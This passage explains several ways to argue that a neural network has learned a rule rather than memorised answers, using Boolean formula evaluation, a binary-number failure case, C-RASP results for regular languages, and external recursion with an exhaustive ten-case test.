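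A network's limited size can also rule out the simplest way it could appear to have learned a rule, which is to store a list of answers. The networks that Kraus and colleagues trained have 25 million parameters, or 800 million bits at 32 bits each. A single formula shape with 16 constants (true or false) and 15 operators ("and" or "or") gives more than two billion formulas, so a network of this size could not store a separate truth value for each. If it correctly evaluated 1,000 of them chosen at random, its accuracy on all two billion would almost certainly be above 99%, and it would need some rule to achieve this. That rule might still fail on larger formulas.

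A random test can also miss a rare failure at familiar sizes. In Zhang and colleagues' binary task, the model failed on numbers made up only of ones. A random sample of 1,000 numbers from the training range would usually contain none of these. Their reconstruction of the model's rule revealed the failure. Such a reconstruction, if correct, can support a claim about untested depths.

Evidence can also come from studying the task instead of the model. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives a method for deciding whether any regular language has a C-RASP program. The method's basic building blocks are brackets with limited nesting. Having such a program predicts generalisation well, so the method can give good reason to expect generalisation before any training. It does not show that a particular network has learned the rule, and it covers only regular languages,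 which do not include unlimited centre embedding.

A finite test can establish correctness at every depth if the recursion takes place outside the network. Suppose a program splits a formula into single operations and sends each to the network in a fresh call. The network receives only ten different questions, four each for "and" and "or" and two for "not", so a test can include all of them. If the network answers all ten correctly and always answers the same question the same way, then by induction the whole system is correct on formulas of every depth that the program has the memory to process. The program contains the rule for every depth, and the network has to learn only the ten answers.
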